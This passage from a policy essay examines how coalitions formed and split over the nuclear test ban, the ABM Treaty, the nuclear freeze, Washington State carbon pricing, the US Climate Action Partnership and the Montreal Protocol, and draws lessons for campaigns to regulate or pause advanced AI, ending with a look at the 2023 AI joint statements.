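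They also asked for four safeguards: an "aggressive" underground testing programme, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better detection of violations. Kennedy promised all four in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test* (1963). He also gave assurances about Cuba and East Germany, which had little to do with testing but mattered to doubtful senators. Cousins ran a citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

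So the Chiefs gave up the chance to catch up in large bombs, and disarmament campaigners accepted a treaty that did not end testing. Khrushchev had also wanted a non-aggression pact between East and West but settled for the test ban alone. The table compares the five years before 1963 with the five years after it, using counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997). The atmospheric counts include a few underwater tests.

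| Country | Atmospheric, 1958–62 | Underground, 1958–62 | Atmospheric, 1964–68 | Underground, 1964–68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 101 | 82 | 0 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 170 | 2 | 0 | 75 |
| Britain | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

American underground testing nearly tripled, and total American tests rose from 183 to 229. The comparison makes the treaty look somewhat worse than it was, because the first period includes a moratorium of almost three years. Soviet testing fell by more than half. Even so, the treaty did not stop the United States from developing weapons, and some of the later explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

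The treaty did reduce fallout. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the three signatories had conducted nearly all of the earlier atmospheric tests.

The campaign for a comprehensive ban then collapsed. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) found that 64% of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had staged a large vigil at the White House in 1962, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 delegates came to its convention. Kimball and Boese think the treaty reduced the pressure for more arms control by removing the most visible part of the arms race. The Joint Chiefs had feared that the treaty would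 cause a "euphoria" in which the West stopped paying for defence. The treaty did cause euphoria, which seems to have harmed the peace movement more than the weapons programme.

Pause advocates who worry that a weak law will reduce the chance of a strong one can reasonably cite this case, though the treaty was not the only cause. Boyer also points to easing tension with Moscow, enthusiasm for nuclear power and the growing obscurity of nuclear strategy. The comprehensive ban had already failed over inspections, so its chances were probably low even without the 1963 treaty. Governments did not conclude one until 1996. The US Senate then rejected it by 51 votes to 48, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and it is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified. Countries have conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, according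 to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

### The fight over missile defence

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's administration announced a plan for Sentinel, a system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to destroy incoming warheads. It would cost about $5 billion and give the country a light defence, mainly against the few missiles China was likely to have. The Army planned sites near several cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads.

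The opponents had little in common. Many scientists argued that an attacker could fool the system with decoys, and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. Doves in Congress wanted to slow the arms race and had lost trust in the Pentagon over Vietnam. Budget critics thought the money would be better spent at home. Residents near the planned sites did not want nuclear warheads in their suburbs.

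Some of these arguments conflicted. A defence that did not work would waste money but perhaps not be very dangerous, while one that worked might frighten Moscow into striking first. The opponents did not have to settle this, because they all wanted the same vote in Congress.

In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, removed one of their complaints by replacing Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos in thinly populated places such as North Dakota instead of cities. Suburban residents had won, and most had little reason to keep fighting, but the scientists, doves and budget critics still objected to the system itself. In August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote.

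Nixon had won approval for his system, but the vote was so close that he could not count on Congress to pay for a larger one. In 1972 he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. In 1974 the two governments cut the ABM limit to one site each. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

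Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, gives a group of American experts much of the credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. No leader had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on theories. Scientists and strategists, including Thomas Schelling, had developed a theory that peace depended on each side knowing the other could strike back after an attack. A country with a good missile defence might think it could survive retaliation, and its rival might then attack early for fear of losing its own missiles. Under this theory, a missile defence was in effect an offensive weapon. Adler argues that the experts' ideas spread within the American government, which made them the basis for negotiations, and then reached the Soviet Union. The experts helped their cause by agreeing closely on a concrete goal and keeping in touch with Soviet scientists.

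*The Purposes of Arms Control* offers a different account, in which the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together. If so, the treaty did not depend on officials accepting the experts' theory. A president who expected Congress to underfund the American system would have wanted to restrict the Soviet one, whatever he thought about deterrence. Disarmament campaigners could support the same text as a first step.

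The omissions from the 1972 agreements also count against a strong version of Adler's claim. The experts' argument against missile defences also applied to accurate missiles that could destroy the other side's silos. Yet the agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States kept building missiles that could carry as many as sixteen each. If the experts' theory had governed the talks, these missiles should have been near the top of the agenda. The theory seems to have shaped policy when budget critics and hawks also had reasons to accept its conclusion, but not when the armed services wanted the weapon.

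The public's influence is also hard to judge. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to Kennedy, saw little public concern about ABMs "either pro or con", but he wrote this before the Army announced the sites. Boyer describes a debate mainly among strategists, columnists and arms-control specialists, though he notes that the North Dakota plan got considerable attention.

The budget critics probably gained the most, since the United States avoided the cost of a nationwide system. Hawks gave up that system and got limits on the Soviet one. Doves won a treaty but no reduction in nuclear weapons, and the superpowers went from competing over the number of missiles to competing over what each missile could do.

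### The nuclear freeze

Boyer thought the public was apathetic partly because nuclear strategy had become so hard to follow. Most people could not judge a treaty about launchers and warheads. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, a proposal anyone could understand.

People with quite different goals could support the freeze. Forsberg hoped attitudes would change enough to eventually end war. Many religious groups wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while others mainly wanted to stop particular weapons, such as the MX, a large new American missile. Some members of Congress only wanted President Ronald Reagan to start talking to Moscow. The freeze was the kind of incompletely theorized agreement that Sunstein liked best.

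The campaign grew very quickly for about two years. On 12 June 1982, perhaps a million people joined a rally in New York for the freeze and disarmament. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that had one on the ballot. The measures did not bind the federal government, so a voter could support one without deciding what to do if the Soviet Union refused a freeze.

The freeze campaign had more difficulty in Congress. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after weeks of amendments. Under one amendment, the freeze would lapse if the United States and the Soviet Union did not go on to reduce their weapons within a set time. This helped win the votes of members who, like Reagan, wanted reductions rather than a freeze. Later that month the House released money for the MX missile, with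 the votes of some members who had just supported the freeze. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

The activists had given up some of the clarity that made their demand popular in return for a resolution with no legal effect. The members of Congress who voted for it gave up very little, because supporting the freeze did not stop them from voting for a new missile.

The campaign was fading by the end of 1984. Reagan had responded to the public's fear in March 1983 by proposing a missile shield that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. In 1984 he defeated Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, in a landslide. The Freeze Campaign merged with SANE in 1987. Scott (2024), in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*, notes that the combined group became the largest peace organisation in the country. It was still much smaller than the movement of 1982.

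Scholars disagree about whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, makes a careful case that it did. Knopf argues that Reagan meant to put off arms talks until he had modernised the American arsenal, but that pressure from the campaign led his administration to start talks with the Soviets earlier than planned and to work faster on its own proposals. The dates fit this reasonably well. Reagan announced a plan in May 1982 for cutting long-range missiles, and talks on it opened in Geneva less than three weeks after the New York rally. Knopf also mentions some evidence that the campaign brought out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons.

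He limits the claim, however. In his cases, which also include the protests against nuclear testing, activists could put a subject on the agenda but had little influence over the terms once serious negotiations began. They could matter again, as Cousins did in 1963, when a president needed votes to ratify a treaty.

Other evidence suggests that the campaign changed little. The United States kept building new nuclear weapons instead of freezing its arsenal. The early talks produced no treaty, and the Soviets walked out in late 1983, after American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, well after the campaign had peaked. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power, and he and Reagan both wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons eventually. If Reagan held that view before the campaign, he may not have needed protesters to persuade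 him.

Knopf took part in the movement as a student, which may incline him to see an effect, but he claims only that it changed the timing of the talks and how much attention officials gave them, which seems about right. That would be a small effect for a movement that brought a million people into the streets, unless the early proposals made the later treaty easier to reach. The 1987 treaty was indeed based on Reagan's 1981 proposal to remove all intermediate-range missiles, but he made that proposal mainly under pressure from protests in Europe, before the American campaign peaked.

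### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison often point out that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it is useful throughout the economy. No event like Hiroshima has given governments a shared view of the danger, either. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without being a close match, since people can also learn from it which policies would not work for AI.

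Like the freeze, "ban superintelligence" is a short demand that people with different aims can support. Legislators could weaken it in the same way, by voting for a loosely defined ban and then for money to speed up AI. The test ban suggests another danger for the alliance. If Congress passed strict rules on children's chatbots, many parents might reasonably feel that they had won, and those who feared loss of control would have to continue without some of their most persuasive allies.

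Verification is harder to compare. The 1963 treaty worked because it banned tests that outsiders could detect. Outsiders can see an AI model's public release much more easily than its training or its use inside a company. A treaty that restricted only releases would be easy to check, but companies could keep using their strongest models in private to build even stronger ones, much as countries moved their nuclear tests underground. Such a treaty would not restrict the automated research that worries the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

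Draft AI treaties would verify compliance by tracking chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Tracking is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and tracking them does little about models whose weights are already public. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks inspectors could make AI treaties about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones, provided that governments develop the methods early.

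Good verification methods may not be enough to secure an agreement. In 1958 the experts largely agreed on how to monitor a test ban, but the talks still failed because Khrushchev did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet territory. Chinese and American leaders may feel the same way about AI data centres, which hold commercial and military secrets. The mistake about Soviet earthquakes is a reason to publish as much of the technical evidence as possible, so that outsiders can find errors before negotiators base their positions on them.

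How widely a treaty must be adopted depends on the danger. The three countries that signed the test ban had conducted 276 of the 280 atmospheric tests in the five years before 1963. Fallout adds up, so a treaty among those three removed most of the harm even though France and China stayed out. A rule about AI and jobs could work the same way, since it would protect workers wherever it applied. A treaty to prevent loss of control may not, because one developer outside it could cause the catastrophe. Supporters of a pause therefore need nearly complete participation, or a way to deny chips to those who refuse, and the test ban gives little guidance on either.

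Agreement between the main rivals would still be a start, and the ABM Treaty needed only two signatures. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other could destroy it. Work that Hatz reviews suggests that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers similarly see mutual restraint as in their interest. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. China might see an AI pause the same way if the United States proposed one while ahead.

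Commercial value is probably the largest difference between the nuclear case and AI. The weapons laboratories had one customer, the government, and Kennedy could reassure them by promising more money for underground tests. Hardly anyone outside government stood to lose from the end of atmospheric testing, apart from a few enthusiasts for using nuclear explosions in engineering, which Kennedy also promised to pursue.

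AI companies sell to customers in nearly every industry, any of whom may object to a halt, and no president could win them all over with a single spending commitment. The nearest equivalent to Kennedy's safeguards would be a promise that companies could keep selling their existing models, as most pause proposals would allow. That might reassure customers, but investors are funding models that do not exist yet. Supporters of acceleration might instead ask for government money for safety research and protected computing power. Pause advocates would then have to judge whether that spending was an acceptable concession or would keep the AI race going, as underground testing kept the arms race going after the 1963 test ban.

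## Environmental politics: allies who split over the remedy

Campaigners who wanted to end all nuclear testing accepted the partial ban of 1963. Climate campaigners in Washington State faced a similar choice in 2016, when a carbon tax came to a vote, but most large environmental groups declined to support it. The state later decided three more measures on carbon pricing.

| Year | Measure | What it did with the money | Climate campaigners who opposed it or held back | Result |
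|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Initiative 732, a carbon tax | Returned it through tax cuts and rebates | Most large environmental groups, and many racial-justice groups | Failed, with 41% in favour |
| 2018 | Initiative 1631, a carbon fee | Spent it on clean energy and affected communities | Few | Failed, with 43% in favour |
| 2021 | Climate Commitment Act, a cap with tradable permits | Spent it mainly on transport, and also on communities, tribes and ecosystems | Three racial-justice groups | Passed the legislature |
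| 2024 | Initiative 2117, to repeal the 2021 law | Ended the spending | Nearly all opposed repeal | Failed, with 38% in favour |

### The carbon tax of 2016

Yoram Bauman, a Seattle economist, wanted a climate policy that conservatives could accept. His group, Carbon Washington, proposed a tax of $25 per metric ton of carbon dioxide by 2018, rising to $100 over 40 years. The $25 tax would have added about 25 cents to a gallon of gasoline. The state would have returned the revenue, roughly $2 billion a year, by cutting the sales tax by one percentage point, nearly abolishing a business tax on manufacturers, and paying rebates of up to $1,500 to 460,000 low-income households.

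A rival group, the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, also wanted to charge for carbon. About 150 labour, conservation and other activist groups formed it in 2015, according to VICE News' *Why environmental groups are rejecting a carbon tax measure in Washington*. The Alliance wanted to spend the money on clean energy and on the communities that pollution harmed most. Aiko Schaefer, who coordinated Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 social justice groups, said that it could not support "giving the money away in tax breaks", according to Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax*. The state's budget office estimated that the measure would cost the state about $225 million a year, at a time when a court had already held the state in contempt for underfunding its schools. Governor Jay Inslee, a prominent advocate of climate action, opposed the tax for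 that reason.

The allies also disagreed over who had written the measure. Bauman's initiative pre-empted a plan that the Alliance was still designing. The Alliance said it had tried to discuss a compromise, but Carbon Washington would not give up the tax swap. Critics complained that the sponsors had left low-income groups and people of colour out of the drafting. A Vox article, excerpted in the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *The left vs. a carbon tax*, described the dispute as one over "who pays, who benefits, and who decides".

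Process and substance are hard to separate here, because groups that had helped write the measure might have changed how it used the money. The think tank Sightline Institute estimated that the rebates would miss about 340,000 low-income families. During drafting, the Alliance could have asked Carbon Washington to include them. But the sponsors of a ballot initiative cannot redraft it once they have collected signatures, and legislators would have had great difficulty amending it for two years after it passed. The Alliance could therefore only support or reject the whole text. An AI group that files an initiative first and asks for endorsements later would put its allies in the same position.

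Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, was the only major environmental organisation to back the tax, but it did not endorse it until July. In *Lessons Learned from the I-732 Campaign*, its director, Gatton (2016), resolved to get involved earlier next time in developing the policy, partly to make it clearer to voters. She also noted that the ballot text used the word "tax" five times.

Bauman hoped that conservative votes would make up for those he lost on the left. Three sitting Republican state senators endorsed the tax, but R Street Institute's *Greens tangled in the Evergreen State's political thicket* quotes Bauman admitting before the election that his efforts to win conservatives had produced little. R Street, a free-market think tank that had argued for carbon taxes, also complained that Carbon Washington had little interest in the kinds of arguments R Street was making.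 Potential allies on the right therefore felt ignored, much as the Alliance did.

Supporters spent $3 million. Opponents spent $1.4 million, most of which came from oil refiners and heavy industry in the last two weeks. About 41% of voters supported the tax. According to Naked Capitalism (2018), a poll soon afterwards found that 67% of voters wanted action on climate change, but almost 30% thought this measure was "too flawed" and preferred to wait for a better one. If those people had voted no, winning over about a third of them would have been enough to pass the tax. That suggests the split among environmentalists could have decided the result, though the poll does not show how many people got their doubts from environmental groups. Jill Mangaliman, whose organisation belonged to the Alliance, told Seattle Weekly only that this was "possible".

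### The fee of 2018

The Alliance's supporters then wrote their own measure with unions, health workers and leaders from nearly two dozen tribal nations. Initiative 1631 would have charged large polluters $15 per ton from 2020, rising by $2 a year until the state met its climate goals. The money would have paid for clean energy, new bus lines, land conservation and retraining for fossil fuel workers.

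Oil and gas interests spent more than $30 million against Washington's carbon fee, and supporters spent $17 million. About 43% of voters approved it. High Country News' *What killed Washington’s carbon tax?* reports that the fee won in only three counties, and that about a quarter of the people who re-elected Democratic senator Maria Cantwell in the same election voted against it.

The united campaign therefore did only about two points better than the divided one. This probably understates the value of unity, because the industry spent more than twenty times as much as in 2016. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the allies' quarrel alone kept Washington from adopting a carbon tax.

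Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the two votes precinct by precinct. Ideology, measured by each precinct's votes on other initiatives, explained 90% of the variation in support for the carbon measures. Conservatives preferred the tax that returned its revenue, and liberals preferred the fee that funded green projects. In a 2019 working paper, the same economists estimated that the campaigns had cut support by about 20 percentage points from what polls had suggested, and forecast that both measures would fail in other states.

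The 90% figure concerns differences between precincts and does not explain why the average precinct voted no. Anderson and colleagues attribute that partly to the cost of energy. *Why did I-1631 fail?* (UW School of Marine and Environmental Affairs, 2018) reports that University of Washington scholars Nives Dolšak, Aseem Prakash and Steven Karceski blamed a dislike of new taxes, especially when the benefits seem to go to other communities. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass* (2018) notes that most of the state's tax and fee initiatives fail whatever their subject. If these explanations are right, supporters of carbon pricing chose a poor way to get it passed. Dolšak thought a cap with tradable permits might have succeeded because it avoided the word "tax".

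Some researchers still think the 2018 coalition was a model. *Building Fair Climate Solutions* (Zhao 2025) summarises a study that compared it with a narrower coalition in Colorado that won a 2019 law to help coal workers but largely left environmental justice groups out of the final decisions. The study concluded that fairness can make a measure harder to pass but builds stronger and more lasting coalitions. Washington's next attempt only partly supports that claim.

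### The law of 2021 and the vote to repeal it

The Climate Commitment Act requires most companies that emit more than 25,000 tons a year to hold a permit, called an allowance, for each ton. The state issues fewer allowances every year and sells most of them at auction. Supporters called the system "cap and invest".

Legislators negotiated this law among themselves while listening to advocates. Electric utilities got free allowances so that they would have no new costs to pass on to customers. Manufacturers that compete with firms in other states also got free allowances, which shrink over time. At least 35% of the investments must benefit communities with heavy pollution, and another 10% must go to projects that tribes support. Moderate Democrats got a clause that delayed the law until the state passed a transport package with a higher gasoline tax, but Inslee later vetoed that clause.

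BP had spent $13 million opposing the 2018 fee, but it paid for publicity supporting the law. Eberhard (2021), in *Washington State Leads the Nation on Climate Action*, calls this "a stunning reversal" and attributes it to climate lawsuits and pressure from shareholders and customers. Yolanda Matthews of Front and Centered thought BP liked a system that let it keep polluting at a profit (Pulkkinen 2021, *Washington Legislature charts ‘new beginning’ in climate change fight*). Both explanations could be true, and a firm facing lawsuits would have reason to prefer predictable rules.

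Front and Centered, Got Green and Puget Sound Sage, which had supported the 2018 fee, opposed the new law. They objected to tradable allowances and backed a rival carbon tax, which stalled in committee. Most other groups from the earlier campaigns supported the law, as did some new allies, including the Washington Black Lives Matter Alliance and a gas industry association. Sharing the drafting in 2018 did not keep the whole coalition together three years later, when the remedy changed.

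The bill first passed the Senate by 25 votes to 24, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SSB 5126* (2021). One switched vote would have defeated it, so any supporter could have demanded a concession. The House approved an amended version by 54 to 43, and the Senate passed that by 27 to 22, with every Republican against it. Supporters did not have to agree on why they backed it. Steve Hobbs, a conservative Democrat, called it "a good compromise" and voted for it with reservations. Rebecca Saldaña, a progressive, said it was "rooted in capitalism" but voted for it because of its provisions for polluted neighbourhoods.

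Roberts (2021), in *Washington state now has the nation's most ambitious climate policy*, gives legislators most of the credit. But voters had also expanded the Democrats' House majority from 50–48 to 57–41 and given them control of the Senate, where a carbon tax had fallen a few votes short in 2018. It is hard to say how much of the success came from better bargaining and how much from having more legislators who wanted a deal.

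Three years later, the hedge fund manager Brian Heywood financed an initiative to repeal the law. Its sponsors argued that the law was raising gasoline prices, but about 62% of voters chose to keep the law. BNN Bloomberg's *Washington state votes to keep carbon tax that was up for repeal* (2024) lists BP, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that campaigned against repeal alongside environmental groups.

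The wording on the ballot is probably part of the explanation. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117* lists three surveys by the same pollster. In May, voters favoured repeal by 41% to 31%. By September, the question included a statement that repeal would decrease funding for transportation, clean air and other programmes, and voters opposed it by 46% to 30%. The October result was almost the same. Voters may also have learned more over the summer, but the size of the swing suggests that the mention of lost funding mattered.

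The law had also created people who stood to lose from its repeal. It had raised $2.3 billion by the time of the vote, according to Cornfield's *Voters reject measure to repeal landmark Washington climate law*, and the state had used some of the money for $200 credits on household electricity bills, which critics called a campaign tactic. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Initiative 2117 Fiscal Impact Statement* lists 37 agencies authorised to spend the money. Front and Centered had opposed the law in 2021, but one of its managers told Mesa (2024) that repeal would have had "huge ramifications across the state". The group still complained that the budget had set aside only 14.6% of that year's funds for the communities it represents.

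The political consultant Ben Anderstone, explaining the 2016 result, said that uncertain people tend to vote no, which also favors the status quo. Their votes kept a carbon price out in 2016 and 2018 and kept one in place in 2024.

AI legislation may not get this protection. A duty to report incidents doesn't fund buses or provide credits on electricity bills, so if opponents tried to repeal it, mainly its original supporters would defend it. A law that funded outside testers, public computing or research at state universities would gain more defenders, though some might care more about the money than safety.

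In June 2026 Washington agreed to link its carbon market with those of California and Québec (ICAP, *Washington, California, and Québec sign agreement to link carbon markets*, 2026). The state had raised nearly $5 billion by then, according to News From The States. Allowance prices at the next auction were the lowest in years (Jones, *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement*, 2026). Cheaper allowances make the law easier to defend, but they also give companies less reason to cut pollution. Some critics had feared this in 2021 because California had issued too many allowances.

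### The US Climate Action Partnership

Large companies and environmental groups had tried a similar bargain in Congress a decade before. In January 2007 ten companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy, DuPont and BP America, joined four environmental organisations in the US Climate Action Partnership and asked Congress for compulsory limits on greenhouse gases. A few months later the Supreme Court ruled that these gases counted as air pollutants under existing law. Companies now faced regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency if Congress did nothing, and most of them thought tradable permits would be cheaper.

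In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed blueprint with a national emissions cap, free allowances for electric utilities, and generous use of offsets, which let a company pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. The National Wildlife Federation, which had since joined, left the partnership because it found the proposal too weak.

Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used much of the blueprint in their bill, which would have cut emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020 and by 83% by 2050. They won support from coal and industrial districts by agreeing to give away about 85% of the allowances at first. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it for conceding too much to polluters. The climate scientist James Hansen also opposed it. He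 wanted a tax that returned all its revenue to the public, and he later endorsed Bauman's initiative.

Supporters never found the 60 votes the bill needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. BP, Caterpillar and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in February 2010. In April, Lindsey Graham, the only Republican senator helping to write a compromise, withdrew. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July.

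Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known diagnosis, *Naming the Problem*, in January 2013. She argued that the partnership had treated the law as a bargain among insiders and had expected its corporate members to bring Republican senators along. But the Republican Party had been turning against climate legislation since about 2007. Conservative media and advocacy groups had persuaded many of its voters that the threat was exaggerated. A senator who cooperated could expect a challenger in the next primary, and support from companies such as General Electric offered little protection.

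Skocpol compared the effort with the campaign for health care reform, which Congress passed in 2010. The unions and community groups in Health Care for America Now had organised in many states and kept pressing wavering Democrats. The climate campaign relied more on national advertising with vague messages about green jobs, and few voters could explain what an allowance was or how it would benefit them. She recommended a cap whose proceeds would go to every citizen as a dividend, which she thought people would notice and defend.

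Joe Romm, who edited the blog Climate Progress, replied that she had let President Barack Obama off too lightly. Obama put health care first and never pressed senators as hard on climate. Better organising may also not have been enough because unemployment was close to 10%, and many Democrats from coal states opposed the bill because their constituents would have paid for it. All 60 Senate votes for the health care bill came from Democrats. A climate bill would have needed either those same coal-state Democrats or several Republicans.

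In a 2019 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They found that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain. The 55% figure depends on how they modelled the market's expectations, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

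Skocpol seems right that the corporate members could not deliver the Republican votes that many of the concessions were meant to win. Her claim that a mass movement would have delivered them is harder to support. Initiative 732 returned its revenue to the public, broadly as she had advised, and still lost, although its sales tax cut was much less visible than a cheque in the mail would have been. The insiders also achieved something, since no earlier bill to cap greenhouse gases had passed either chamber.

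AI companies and safety groups could write a blueprint of this kind more easily than they could get it passed. The companies would keep negotiating while they feared something worse, such as a ban or a different law in every state. If an election removed that threat, they could leave, and the safety groups would have made their concessions for nothing. Groups outside the negotiations that demand a ban can help the insiders by keeping the threat alive, but they can also endanger a deal. In 2009, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth asked members of Congress to vote against a bill that passed the House by seven votes.

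### The Montreal Protocol

DuPont had been through a similar negotiation before it helped found the partnership. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont and other producers spent the next decade disputing the evidence, and an industry group fought new rules in Washington.

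When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet proved what caused it. American negotiators wanted to cut CFCs by about 95% eventually. The European Community, home to several large producers, had preferred to cap output near its existing level. The two sides agreed on a freeze followed by cuts that would reach 50% by the end of the 1990s. Many scientists thought this was too little to protect the ozone layer.

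Doubtful governments could accept the treaty because the early steps were cheap, while more worried governments had ways to strengthen it later. Expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, starting in 1990. After each review, the parties could speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote if that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' CFC use. The new schedule then bound every party without further ratification. But adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each country could refuse.

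The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and restrictions on products containing the chemicals followed. A producer outside the treaty would lose most of its foreign customers, so one country's decision to join gave its trading partners a reason to do the same. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), regards the trade restrictions as central to the treaty's success. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change.

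In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Money was one reason DuPont changed sides. CFCs made up only a small share of its sales and earned modest profits, and the substitutes would be more expensive and harder for small rivals to make. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that the company saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with a profitable product if governments banned the commodity.

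American CFC producers also feared being regulated alone. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the Environmental Protection Agency act on CFCs. The producers expected strict rules at home that would leave foreign markets to their European competitors. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, their industry association endorsed international limits.

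Profit and competition explain that endorsement better than they explain what DuPont did in 1988. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in production. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had fallen over the Northern Hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interests had hardly changed in three weeks, so the science must have influenced the decision, and fear of lawsuits and public anger may have too.

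The role of substitutes is easy to exaggerate. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, because no customer would pay several times as much for a replacement while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasises how much of the progress came after 1987, when thousands of companies that used CFCs gained a reason to do without them. Much of this progress surprised the chemical companies. Electronics firms, for example, found they could clean circuit boards with water, or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

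Even so, producers could believe that substitutes were possible, and without that belief they would probably have fought much harder. American officials also expected cutting CFCs to bring large benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer. In a 2007 article comparing this treaty with the Kyoto climate agreement, Sunstein noted that they expected these benefits to exceed the costs by so much that the United States would have gained by acting alone. The United States could not expect a similar gain from cutting greenhouse gases alone.

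A modest AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews and its power to tighten limits by vote. The 1963 test ban had neither, so supporters of a full ban had to start again after the public had lost interest. Pause advocates and sceptics could both accept such a clause, as they could a trigger, because they expect different evidence to emerge. But a country that agreed to be outvoted on refrigerants might refuse to be outvoted on a technology it considered vital to its defence. Members could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out, though this would have little effect on a country that made its own.

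Substitutes are the weakest part of the comparison. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and did not care which chemical they got. An AI company's customers might likewise accept a system with tested safeguards in place of a more dangerous one. A rule that took effect in five years could give companies a reason to develop those safeguards, as the cuts in CFCs gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. Supporters of regulation can reasonably hope for this, but it would not satisfy people who think no safe version of superintelligence is within reach, because they would expect the deadline to arrive before a safe substitute existed.

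## Joint statements on AI and what signatures achieve

Carbon prices and ozone limits required allies to agree on rates, dates and penalties. People who worry about AI have more often started with a joint statement, because signing one is much easier than accepting a law. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised three of the four best-known statements, and the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, organised the fourth. Of the four, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the one that contained no remedy.

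| Statement | Remedy in the text | Heads of large AI developers who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4 | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | None | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None of those three |
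| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI |

### The two statements of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also listed longer-term remedies, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, watermarks and liability for harm. Someone who supported audits but thought a pause unworkable had to accept or reject the whole letter.

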